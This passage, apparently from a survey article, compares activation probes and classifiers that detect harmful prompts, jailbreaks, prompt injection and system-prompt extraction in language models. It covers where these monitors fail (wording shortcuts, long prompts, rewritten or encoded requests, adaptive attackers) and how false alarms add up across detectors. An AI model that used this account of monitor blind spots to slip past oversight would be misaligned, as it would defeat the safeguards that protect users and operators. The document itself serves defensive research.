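In the last row, the probe flagged harmless instructions more than ten times as often as harmful requests. A badly placed threshold can't explain that, because a probe that ranked the prompts correctly would flag more of the harmful ones at any threshold. Four of the seven models had the same problem with ForbiddenQuestions on both harmful benchmarks. A likely reason is that the probes learned to tell questions from commands, since ForbiddenQuestions consists mostly of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands.

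Several controls support the view that the probes learned wording. The probes' accuracy dropped on "cleaned" prompts, which kept the sentence structure of harmful requests but not the harm. When GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned AdvBench prompts, the share that the probes correctly classified as harmless rose from 24% to 83% in Gemma-3-4B, from 21% to 96% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 26% to nearly 100% in Qwen2.5-14B. Individual words also mattered, as the probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of harmless XSTest prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about killing a Python process.

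The rephrasing test did not include harmful requests rephrased in the same way. If the probes missed those as well, they would be tracking little except phrasing. The researchers also found that a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases reached 84 to 100% accuracy on the original benchmarks. This shows that vocabulary alone is enough to do well on the benchmarks, but not that the probes relied on it.

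When the researchers asked the models directly whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly 96.5 to 100% of the time. Asking the question changes what a model computes, however, as did the instruction that David and Fomin appended to each message. The probes failed about as badly whichever layer they read (first, middle or last), and about as badly on a base model with no chat training. For these plain requests, the problem was therefore probably what the probes learned.

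### Better comparison texts

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tests that explanation directly by changing the training data. It studies prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material, such as an email, that the model reads for a user. In the usual evaluation, the median AUROC over six models was 0.99. It fell to 0.87 when the probe had to distinguish each attack from a matching clean conversation. Adding matched clean conversations to the training data raised the median to 0.98 for applications that the probe had seen. The activations already contained a good signal, but the probe had not learned to use it from the standard training data.

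Variety in the training data also seems to help. *Latent Undertow* retrained its probes with each of 29 datasets left out in turn. The best design had an average AUROC of 0.918 on the left-out datasets, compared with 0.998 on familiar ones. The average covers only seven of the 29 datasets, because the others contain only harmful or only harmless prompts and AUROC needs both. Performance still fell, but much less than it did for probes trained on only one harmful and one harmless collection. In a similar test, *When Benchmarks Lie* reports 0.912 for probes on raw activations and 0.838 for probes on SAE latents.

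### An untrained score with the same weakness

Even an untrained detector can depend on wording. Nikolenko and colleagues measured a jailbreak signal based on entropy, the uncertainty of a model's intermediate predictions of the next token. Their best score for Llama and Qwen is the share of steps from one token to the next at which entropy falls. For example, entropies of 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2 fall in three of the four steps, giving a score of 0.75. For Gemma, they count rises instead.

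The table shows how the average AUROC of this score depends on the harmless prompts:

| Model | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

The second set comes from JailbreakBench and includes a request to explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. All three AUROCs on this set are below 0.5, so the harmless prompts tended to show the supposed sign of an attack more strongly than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score reflects a prompt's structure rather than its harmfulness. Some labels are debatable, since the harmless set also includes a request for an email asking someone for their login details, but this can hardly explain such a large drop.

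Prompt length could also explain the result, but the study doesn't test this. In Llama, the highest first-layer entropy anywhere in the prompt separated harmful from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.930. Longer prompts tend to have a higher maximum because they contain more values, so a difference in length could produce much of that separation. The study is about jailbreaks, but its harmful prompts come from benchmarks of harmful requests, so it offers little evidence about jailbreak techniques.

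### Signals that the last token misses

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, studies probes that read only the final token of a prompt. Doda trained them on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on the same harmful requests with and without a jailbreak template around them. The table also includes a second detector, a trajectory model trained on the same plain prompts:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
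|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests caught by the probe | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests in jailbreak templates caught by the probe | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts flagged by the probe | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Requests in jailbreak templates caught by the trajectory model | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts flagged by the trajectory model | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

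Doda ran the same probe over the earlier tokens of the jailbreaks that the probe had missed. In 35 to 55% of these, depending on the model, the original request still appeared word for word. In all of those prompts, the probe's highest score within the request was above its threshold, averaging at least 0.946 out of 1 in each model. At the final token, the average scores were between 0.12 and 0.17. Doda concludes that evidence of harm was visible earlier in the prompt and had faded by the end.

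The high scores alone don't establish this. When Doda took the highest score over all the tokens of a prompt, the probe flagged every jailbreak but also every harmless XSTest prompt. In Llama, the highest score averaged 0.998 on both those harmless prompts and the missed requests. There is no reason to expect a probe trained only on final tokens to give sensible scores on other tokens.

The trajectory model is better evidence. Doda reduced each token's activation to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless prompts. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as moving between a few unobserved states, here two, each of which tends to produce certain values. For a prompt with T tokens and reduced activations z, the score is:

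score = [log p_harmful(z) − log p_harmless(z)] / T

A higher score means the sequence fits the harmful model better. This detector caught about 90 to 95% of the jailbreaks that the final-token probe had missed, with far fewer false alarms on XSTest. Since the training prompts were the same, the improvement must come from the readout. Widening the final-token probe from 64 to 1,024 dimensions raised detection only from 72% to 78% in Llama and lowered it from 64% to 56% in OLMo3.

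Doda did not put harmless requests inside the jailbreak templates, so the trajectory model might be responding partly to the templates. XSTest's short questions would not reveal this.

Other work also suggests that results depend on where in the text activations are read. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) find in *TrajGuard* that activations recorded while a model writes its answer carry stronger and more stable signs of risk than those from the prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues found a weak contrast where the answer begins. The two results may be compatible, since a harmful answer becomes easier to recognize as the model writes more of it.

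Which model component a probe uses can matter as much as which token it uses. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) compared probes on the residual stream with probes on the outputs of attention or the MLPs. On chemical weapons requests, probes on MLP outputs scored 7 to 12 percentage points higher on a version of AUROC that gives extra weight to low false-alarm rates.

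### Long prompts and Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, provide the best example of a new readout repairing a failure. The team, at Google DeepMind, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data contained 3,175 examples, nearly all short prompts, with only 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The tests included harmful requests buried in very long computer code, conversations that gradually became harmful, known jailbreaks, and requests that another model had rewritten as stories. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed:

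| Detector | Short prompts | Long prompts | Several turns | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe with rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
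| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because the harmless text outweighs the harmful request. If each token of a 100-token request scores +5 and each of the 900,000 tokens of surrounding code scores −1, the average is (500 − 900,000) / 900,100, or about −1, which is almost the same as the score for the code alone.

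An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but even small weights add up over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The rolling version applies the weights only within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. With α_j for a token's weight and v_j for its score:

score = the highest value, over all windows, of (Σ α_j v_j) / (Σ α_j)

In the example, a window inside the request scores +5 regardless of how much code surrounds it. Misses fell from 87.9% to 3.0% between the two versions of the attention probe. Both were trained on the same short prompts, so this is strong evidence that the signal was already present. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

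Taking the maximum score can also cause false alarms, because a longer prompt has more chances to contain a high score by chance. One such probe caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The rolling attention probe from Kramár and colleagues flagged 1.2%. This is far better than the result Doda got by taking the maximum of a final-token probe, probably because Kramár and colleagues trained their probe on whole prompts.

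Changing the readout did much less for the other shifts. The rolling probe still missed 26% of attacks over several turns and 42% of rewritten requests. Its overall error was only 2.6% because the formula weights the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as a miss rate. Gemini missed about half as many of the rewritten requests, so a language model could recognize the harm in many of them. The uncertainty is large, and Kramár and colleagues don't claim to have found the best design. Their main tests cover only cyberattacks, so the gains apply to new attack types and longer prompts, not new harm types.

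### Transfer between forms of the same harm

One of the highest published transfer figures is an AUROC of up to 98.85% (0.9885), from He, Sel and colleagues. They trained probes to detect requests involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to understand five ciphers and applied the existing probe, unchanged, to encoded text. These are the results:

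| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Encoded text, before the model learned the ciphers | about 0.60 |
| Encoded text, after the model learned the ciphers | up to 0.9885 |
| Plain text | 0.999 |

The researchers trained the probe on the same kind of harm they tested it on, but without the ciphers or the change in the model's weights. The result shows that a probe can detect a familiar harm in an unfamiliar form and can still work after the model is fine-tuned. It doesn't show whether a probe trained on weapons requests would detect hate speech or spam.

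The test before fine-tuning is also a rare clear case of a missing signal. The model couldn't decode the text, so it contained almost no information about the text's meaning for a probe to find.

Detectors can also transfer nearly perfectly between attacks of the same class. *BASIS* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-8B using one of six kinds of prompt injection at a time, and each probe ranked the other five perfectly. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for prompts that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was left out of training in turn, the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks in that family and raised no false alarms.

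In the leakage test, however, the harmless prompts came from the same pool as those used in training, so only the attacks were new. *When Benchmarks Lie* makes a similar criticism of an earlier detector, whose developers held out attack types but took the training and test prompts from the same datasets. A probe can pass such a test by recognizing the familiar harmless prompts. The near-perfect scores may still reflect a real signal that the attacks share, since all the attacks in each study have the same aim.

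### New jailbreaks over time

Outside a laboratory, new types arrive gradually. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. Its main detector is a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B that classifies the text itself rather than probing another model. After the detector was trained on the first month of data, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

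Weekly retraining corrected most of this, even when the detector learned from its own labels for each week's prompts instead of new human labels. With false alarms held at 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks with either kind of label, compared with 95.8% without retraining.

This probably worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. About three quarters of them came from just 76 templates, which the researchers sampled repeatedly according to their popularity and combined with different harmful requests. Two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the dataset were much harder to detect. Among the prompts that had produced harmful answers, the retrained detector caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. A separate method puts other harmful requests into a suspicious prompt and checks whether a model answers them, so it depends less on the wording of the attack. It caught 51%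 of the first kind and 79% of the second.

One of the smaller experiments is closer to a probe. Piet and colleagues froze the Llama model and trained only a classification layer on top of it. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%:

| Training of the classification layer | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|
| First month only | 96.4% |
| Weekly retraining with its own labels | 95.6% |
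| Weekly retraining with human labels | 99.9% |

The frozen model's activations evidently contained enough information to catch nearly all the later jailbreaks, though the layer trained on the first month used only part of it. The result doesn't show whether old and new jailbreaks share a signal, because the layer could learn separate signs for each from human labels.

### The leave-one-type-out test

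To find out why a probe fails on a new type, researchers can compare it with a probe trained on that type. The comparison has four steps:

1. Pair every harmful text with a harmless one of similar length and style. For a jailbreak, this means a harmless request inside the same template.
2. Train a probe on every type but one. Choose its layer, token position, score direction and threshold without using the missing type.
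3. Train a second probe of the same design on the missing type, with the same number of examples.
4. Test both probes on new texts of the missing type.

The requests inside the attacks need to vary too. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a published set of suffix attacks that all contained the same request, so a detector could do well by recognizing that one request. The researchers rebuilt the set with 850 different requests and tested the requests without the suffixes.

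Suppose the missing type is hate speech, and a probe trained on the other types reaches an AUROC of only 0.55 on it. Two repairs can help to identify the cause: retraining the probe with more closely matched harmless texts, and reading a different token, layer or component. These invented AUROCs show what each cause would typically look like:

| Cause | Probe trained on hate speech, original place | Probe trained on other types, better-matched texts | Probe trained on other types, different place |
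|---|---|---|---|
| No common signal | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Common signal not learned | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Common signal read at the wrong place | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

Real results would be harder to interpret, because a probe can have more than one of these problems. A probe trained on the missing type may also do well at a poor location by learning signs specific to that type. If neither fix works, a common signal is less likely, but another kind of probe might still find one.

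Examples of a new type usually come from a new collection of texts, and a change of collection can lower a detector's score even when the type is familiar. Researchers can measure that effect by leaving one collection of a familiar type out of training and testing on it. If a probe scores 0.95 on familiar data, 0.88 on a new collection of a familiar type and 0.70 on a new type, about 0.07 of the loss comes from the change of collection. The remaining 0.18 is a better estimate of the effect of the new type than the full loss of 0.25.

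None of the studies described here combines all these steps across harm types as different as hate speech, spam and malware. The best evidence on why detectors score poorly on new data comes from fixing one problem at a time, such as by using matched conversations for prompt injection or rolling windows for long prompts. Both fixes show that the probe can be the cause even when the model's activations contain a usable signal.

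## Building one detector or several

Even when a model's activations contain a usable signal, a developer has to decide how many detectors to build on it. The answer depends partly on whether different harms leave a common trace. It also depends on how many labeled examples exist, how many false alarms users will tolerate, and what should happen after an alarm. Current systems follow three main designs:

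| Design | What it reads | Training labels | Output | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | the model's activations | harmful or safe | one number | very small |
| Separate outputs | the same activations | a label for each type | one number per type | small for each added type |
| Detectors in stages | activations, then the text | harmful or safe | one decision | small for most traffic, larger for what the first stage flags |

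### One score for every harm

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, report that a single direction at a single layer separates safe from unsafe text. That sounds like a universal detector, but they fit a new direction for each dataset, subject area and language. Each one needs 500 labeled training examples (200 in languages other than English) and another 100 to choose the layer. In practice, this is a recipe for building many small detectors. These are the average F1 scores of their classifiers on Llama-3.2-3B:

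| Classifier fitted to | F1 |
|---|---|
| Finance | 0.99 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.96 |
| Prompt injection | 0.87 |
| Social media messaging | 0.79 |
| Implicit hate speech (the ToxiGen dataset) | 0.74 |

Implicit hate speech was hard to detect even with a direction of its own, so a separate detector doesn't make every type easy to detect. The best ready-made guard model, a separate language model trained to recognize harmful text, scored only 0.67 on ToxiGen. But the researchers fitted their own classifiers to each dataset and used the guard models unchanged, so the comparison between them is uneven.

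Their claim that the direction causally controls the model's view of safety rests on a circular test. They subtracted the classifier's own direction from the activations of unsafe texts and gave the result back to the same classifier. If the classifier's score is w · x + b, subtracting α units along w changes it to:

w · (x − αw/‖w‖) + b = (w · x + b) − α‖w‖

The score has to fall whatever the direction represents, so a classifier that had learned to recognize email formatting would pass the same test. To show that the direction plays a causal role, the experiment would need to measure the language model's own answers.

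HERALD, from Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, is closer to a true single detector. At each layer it uses a direction that takes account of how much texts vary within each class:

v = S⁻¹(μ_harmful − μ_safe)

The two μ's are the average activations, and S measures the variation within the classes. HERALD then computes the cosine similarity between this direction and the prompt's last-token activation at every layer. Seven features, including the final value, the total rise and the layer where the similarity first becomes unusually high, summarize this curve. A network with only 288 parameters turns the features into one score.

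The curves differ by type. For jailbreaks, the similarity became unusually high around layer 7 and rose in 83% of the steps between layers. For social stereotypes, it became unusually high around layer 19 and rose in 58% of the steps. This is some evidence that the two types leave different traces, although the late rise for stereotypes could also mean that the shared directions fit them poorly. HERALD uses these differences to reach its score but doesn't report the type.

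Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on WildGuardMix, a broad collection of plain and adversarial prompts, and tested it on eight datasets. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100 for five of them:

| Test set | HERALD, range over four models | Best of four guard models |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 92.1–98.4 | 96.9 |
| HarmBench | 97.4–98.6 | 98.1 |
| Aegis | 82.4–88.7 | 88.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.4–73.1 | 81.5 |
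| ToxicChat | 62.7–74.6 | 78.9 |

The HERALD paper says its detector beats every guard model on WildJailbreak with all four underlying models, but its figures support this only for OLMo2-7B. It also reports a gap of 2 to 4 points on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, but with Llama-3.1-8B the gaps are 14 and 12 points respectively. The average for that model is still 86.3, which is high enough to hide the weak result on toxic conversation. Yin and colleagues' detector had a similar weakness.

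SIREN, the detector presented in *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that training data explains much of this. For each layer, SIREN averages the activations over all tokens and trains a linear probe on the result. It keeps the entries with the largest probe weights and multiplies them by a number that reflects how well that layer's probe did on validation data. If three layers had F1 scores of 70, 76 and 80, their multipliers would be 0, 0.6 and 1. A small network then combines the entries from all layers into one harmful-or-safe score.

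Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on seven datasets, including the four in the next table. Both detectors here read Llama-3.1-8B, and the figures are again macro-F1:

| Test set | HERALD, trained only on WildGuardMix | SIREN, trained on all four and three others |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| Aegis | 84.1 | 82.9 |
| ToxicChat | 64.9 | 83.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 69.5 | 92.0 |

The two detectors perform about equally well on the dataset they were both trained on. SIREN does far better on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, where only SIREN had training examples, but not on Aegis. The detectors also read the activations differently, so training data may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results suggest that one output can cover quite different kinds of text if the training data include them.

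Combining layers also helped. On Qwen3-4B, the best single-layer probes averaged about 79, while SIREN reached 86.7. On Llama-3.2-1B, using only 571 of 32,706 activation entries gave an average of 84.0, compared with 85.8 for the best setting. However, SIREN averages over tokens, which is risky for long prompts, as the Gemini probes showed. Jiao and colleagues also merged all harm categories into one label, so their results can't show whether SIREN misses a particular category within a dataset.

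Sentinel has much narrower training data. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (2026), Liu, He and colleagues trained it on 1,000 sexual prompts and 1,000 harmless descriptions of home scenes. It combines last-token activations from a few layers, chosen so that they respond differently to reworded prompts.

On Qwen3-4B, Sentinel had an AUROC of 1.000 on three collections. Two contain disguised sexual or otherwise harmful prompts, and the third also covers violence, hate and self-harm. On a fourth collection, which mixes tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text, its AUROC was only 0.601, which brings the average to 0.900. Across six models, its AUROC on the mixed collection ranged from 0.601 to 0.783, while an ordinary text classifier for sexual content reached 0.843. Sentinel's accuracy on that collection was about 84% for every model, but a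 weak detector could reach that if most of the texts belong to one class.

Sentinel also scored 91% on a set of jailbreaks, ahead of three other detectors with access to the model's internals. Liu, He and colleagues describe this score as the share of prompts flagged as unsafe, so it apparently doesn't account for false alarms. Against an attacker who knew how the detector worked, a version that read one layer failed every time, and the full version failed in up to 58% of attempts. They call such attacks effectively infeasible, which seems inconsistent with a failure rate that high.

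*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) also reports results that vary by dataset, with F1 scores of 99% on WildJailbreak but 83% and 84% on two broader safety collections. Its probes predict only "harmful" or "safe", which the paper lists as a limitation because real deployments may need more detailed risk scores.

### Separate outputs from the same activations

A model computes its activations once, and any number of probes can read them. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, trained separate probes for toxicity, harmful requests, sentiment and emotion. Each probe learns which tokens matter within each layer and then which layers matter for its task. Their main model is Llama-3.2-3B, with these running costs:

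| Setup | Time per prompt | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 26 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With a probe that takes fixed averages or maximums | 30 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With a probe that learns simple weights | 31 ms | 6.7 GB |
| With the largest probe | 40 ms | 7.0 GB |
| With WildGuard as a separate guard model | 100 ms | 21.1 GB |

The researchers timed one probe at a time. If each probe adds the same time when several run together, four of the largest probes would bring the time to about 82 ms, still less than one guard model takes. Four of the probes with simple weights would take about 44 ms. The model generated only one token per prompt in the test, so the probes would add a much smaller share of the total time in a normal conversation.

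Separate probes still depend on their training data. The largest probe had an F1 of 84.5% on ToxicChat when trained on that dataset and 72.9% when trained on WildGuardMix. The simplest probe fell from 73.5% to 53.3%. Meyoyan and Del Corro warn that such probes may fail unnoticed on new harm categories, and they recommend keeping a full guard model where threats change quickly.

*Language Model Security Modules* (2026) extends the design to a runtime system with 15 detection targets on Qwen3-4B, each with its own linear probes and thresholds. All the probes in a deployed policy read the same captured activation, and an operator can change the active rules by editing a configuration file. The system holds back the whole response until the model finishes, so it can discard everything if a probe is triggered, but users can't see the answer as it is generated.

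A detector can score each category separately without access to the model it guards. Stepanov and Smechov's Opir, for example, is a family of small, independent text classifiers. An Opir model takes a text and a list of candidate labels and gives each label its own score, so a message can count as both toxic and a jailbreak. The full label set has 996 entries in 16 main categories. Smaller versions are trained only to classify text as "safe" or "unsafe".

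Their results show how much an average can hide. The figures are macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 1:

| Opir version | Average over 12 tests | ToxicChat, toxicity | ToxicChat, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, separate labels | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Multilingual, separate labels | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Smallest, safe or unsafe only | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.04 |

Jailbreaks are rare in ToxicChat, so a classifier that called every prompt safe would score nearly 0.5 on them. The smallest version scored 0.04, so it must have flagged almost every prompt, yet its average of 0.62 looks only mediocre. The multilingual version also failed on jailbreaks, although its developers trained it with separate jailbreak labels. Separate labels therefore don't prevent such failures, though they make them easier to find.

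The large version of Opir takes about 26 ms to process a text of 1,024 tokens, and the smallest takes about 9 ms. These times aren't directly comparable with Meyoyan and Del Corro's, which come from a different test. Opir has to process the text from scratch, but it also works with commercial models whose activations outsiders can't read.

### A cheap probe with a second detector behind it

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented production design, Anthropic's system for detecting conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from all of Claude's layers as Claude writes. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the conversation to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. That classifier reads the request and the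 answer together, because attackers can disguise an answer to look harmless on its own.

The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the system refuses any conversation with a combined score above zero. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25 and the conversation continues. If the probe gives +4 instead, the combined score is 0.85 and the system refuses, although the classifier still scores the conversation as harmless.

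Training a probe to watch an answer as it appears is difficult, because the labels cover whole conversations and the early part of a harmful one may be innocent. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. They also give each position t, with averaged score z_t, this weight in training:

w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

Three positions with scores of −2, −1 and 3 get weights of about 1%, 2% and 98%. Training therefore gives little weight to the innocent opening of a harmful conversation, and it heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless one.

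The second detector is useful because it makes different mistakes. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the classifier blocked more attacks than either did alone. The researchers used the test data to choose the weights for this comparison, so the measured gain is somewhat optimistic.

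They compared four versions of the system. A "high-risk vulnerability" here is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions:

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and answer | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
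| Two external classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then external classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe saves a lot of computation because it sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier. The system refuses fewer than one in 100 of those conversations.

The evidence that it is also safer is weaker, because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the original system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities. If attempts were independent, there would be a 12% chance of finding one or none at that rate. Cunningham and colleagues also contrast the 0.050% refusal rate with 0.38% in an earlier paper, but in their table the two-stage system without a probe refused slightly less traffic.

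A low overall refusal rate can also hide a high rate for one group of users. The researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. Suppose one request in 200 is a legitimate question about biology or chemistry, and all refusals are of those questions. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% would then mean that one in ten of them is refused.

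According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses stages somewhat differently. A fast classifier first detects whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a second classifier, which needs more computation, classifies whether the conversation is dangerous. Both companies' systems concentrate on a few severe harms. Covering hate speech and spam in the same way would require more training data and probably more detectors.

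### How false alarms add up

Suppose four detectors each flag 1% of normal messages, and the system acts whenever any of them raises an alarm. If their errors are independent, a normal message passes all four with a probability of 0.99⁴, or 0.961. The system therefore flags 3.9% of normal messages. To keep the total at 1%, each detector's false-alarm rate p has to satisfy:

1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.01

This gives p = 0.25%. If 15 independent detectors each flagged 1% of normal messages, the system would flag 14% of them. Keeping the total at 1% would require each detector to flag no more than 0.067%.

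In practice the errors overlap, because the same awkward messages confuse several detectors. A medical question about overdoses might look like both self-harm and drug abuse. For 10,000 normal messages and four detectors at 1%, the total depends on the overlap:

| Overlap between false alarms | Normal messages flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 400 |
| Independent errors | 394 |
| 60 messages flagged by all four, plus 40 more by each detector alone | 220 |
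| Complete | 100 |

Setting each detector to 0.25% guarantees a total of at most 1%, because the total cannot exceed the sum of the separate rates. This setting is stricter than necessary when the detectors' errors overlap. In the third row, each detector could run at about 0.45% if the overlap kept the same proportions. A developer should therefore measure the combined rate on real traffic instead of calculating it from the separate rates.

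When detectors run in stages and a message is refused only if both flag it, overlap has the opposite effect and increases false alarms. Suppose the first detector flags 5% of normal messages and the second would flag 1% if it ran on all of them. If their errors are independent, both flag only 0.05%. If the first also flags every normal message that the second would flag, both flag 1%, and the first stage saves computation without reducing false alarms.

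Stricter thresholds also mean fewer detections, which can cancel the advantage of specialized detectors. The earlier cosine example can be extended to show this. Suppose there are four harm types, and each shifts texts by two standard deviations along its own direction. The table compares one detector that uses the average direction with four specialized ones, with both designs held to 1% false alarms in total:

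| Cosine between the harm directions | Harmful texts caught by the average direction | Harmful texts caught by four specialized detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 26% | 27% |
| 0 | 9% | 22% |

Four detectors catch more than twice as much as one when the directions are unrelated, but they are hardly better than one when the directions overlap substantially, even after allowing for the overlap in their false alarms. The comparison assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the general detector uses a single direction. A network such as SIREN's can learn to respond to any of several directions, so it could do better than a detector that uses the average direction while still producing one score.

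### Thresholds for different responses

On one collection, Sentinel on Qwen3-4B had a perfect AUROC but only 89% accuracy, so its threshold must have been misplaced. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), on monitoring AI agents, distinguishes more generally between what a probe can detect and whether a fixed alarm rule meets the operator's needs. Across its four targets, practical requirements such as calibration changed the conclusions suggested by AUROC alone.

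The best threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. If p is the probability that a text is harmful, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile when pM > (1 − p)F, or:

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose hiding a genuine message is nine times as bad as letting one piece of spam through. The threshold for spam is then 0.9. If missing a request for help with a weapon is 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless one, the threshold for weapons is 0.01. A text with a probability of 0.3 should pass as possible spam but not as a possible weapons request. A system with one general score of 0.3 has no way to apply this rule. (Raw probe scores are often not true probabilities, so a developer has to calibrate them first.)

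The right response also differs by type. A platform might move spam to a junk folder, send hate speech to a moderator, offer help to someone who mentions self-harm and refuse a request for malware. It has to know the type to choose among these responses, even if a single signal inside the model detects all four perfectly.

But separate labels help only if they are reasonably accurate, and identifying the type of harm is harder than detecting harm. The large version of Opir averaged 54% accuracy over 17 tests of harm categories. It reached 83% on the subcategories of WildGuardMix, part of which was in its training data, but only 26% on the specific behaviors in JailbreakBench. At that level, many users would get the wrong response. A system could use specialized responses only for high-confidence labels and send everything else to a general review.

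### Conditions that favor each design

A single detector with one score makes sense when every alarm leads to the same action, such as a refusal or a human review. It needs only harmful-or-safe labels and one threshold, and it can learn from types that have too few examples for a detector of their own. With 30 examples of a rare harm, a separate probe on 4,096 activation values would probably learn accidental differences. A single detector can also learn from examples of related types, provided the model represents them similarly. However, common types may dominate its training, and its average performance may hide failures on the others. Testing it on each type separately reduces that risk without requiring separate detectors.

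Separate outputs are better when the operator responds differently to each type and has a few hundred good examples of each. Computation is rarely an obstacle, since fifteen linear probes on one vector of 4,096 numbers need about 61,000 multiplications, compared with billions for the model itself. It takes more work to label examples, set thresholds and recheck each detector whenever the underlying model changes. Adding detectors can also increase the total number of false alarms, so a probe for a type that a general score already catches may do more harm than good.

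A set of specialized detectors has none for a type of attack nobody anticipated, while a general detector may catch it if it resembles something in the training data. The tests on left-out types showed that neither approach is dependable. Adding a detector that reads the text itself helps somewhat because it fails on different inputs, which is a reason to run detectors in stages. But a staged system misses every attack that its first detector misses. If the first catches 95% of attacks and the second confirms 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. The first detector's threshold therefore has to be low, and the operator has to accept reviewing more normal traffic.

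Running detectors in stages suits services with heavy traffic and a few severe harms, where a careful second check is worthwhile but too expensive to run on every message. A small service might reasonably run one guard model on everything instead, especially if it uses a commercial model whose activations it can't read.

The designs can also work together. A general probe could screen all traffic, and separate classifiers could then label only the messages it flags. If the probe cleared 95% of normal messages, the total false-alarm rate could not exceed 5%, however many classifiers followed. This arrangement would suit a platform that has to handle spam, hate speech and jailbreaks differently, provided the probe catches all three. The ToxicChat results suggest that a probe trained mainly on harmful requests might not.
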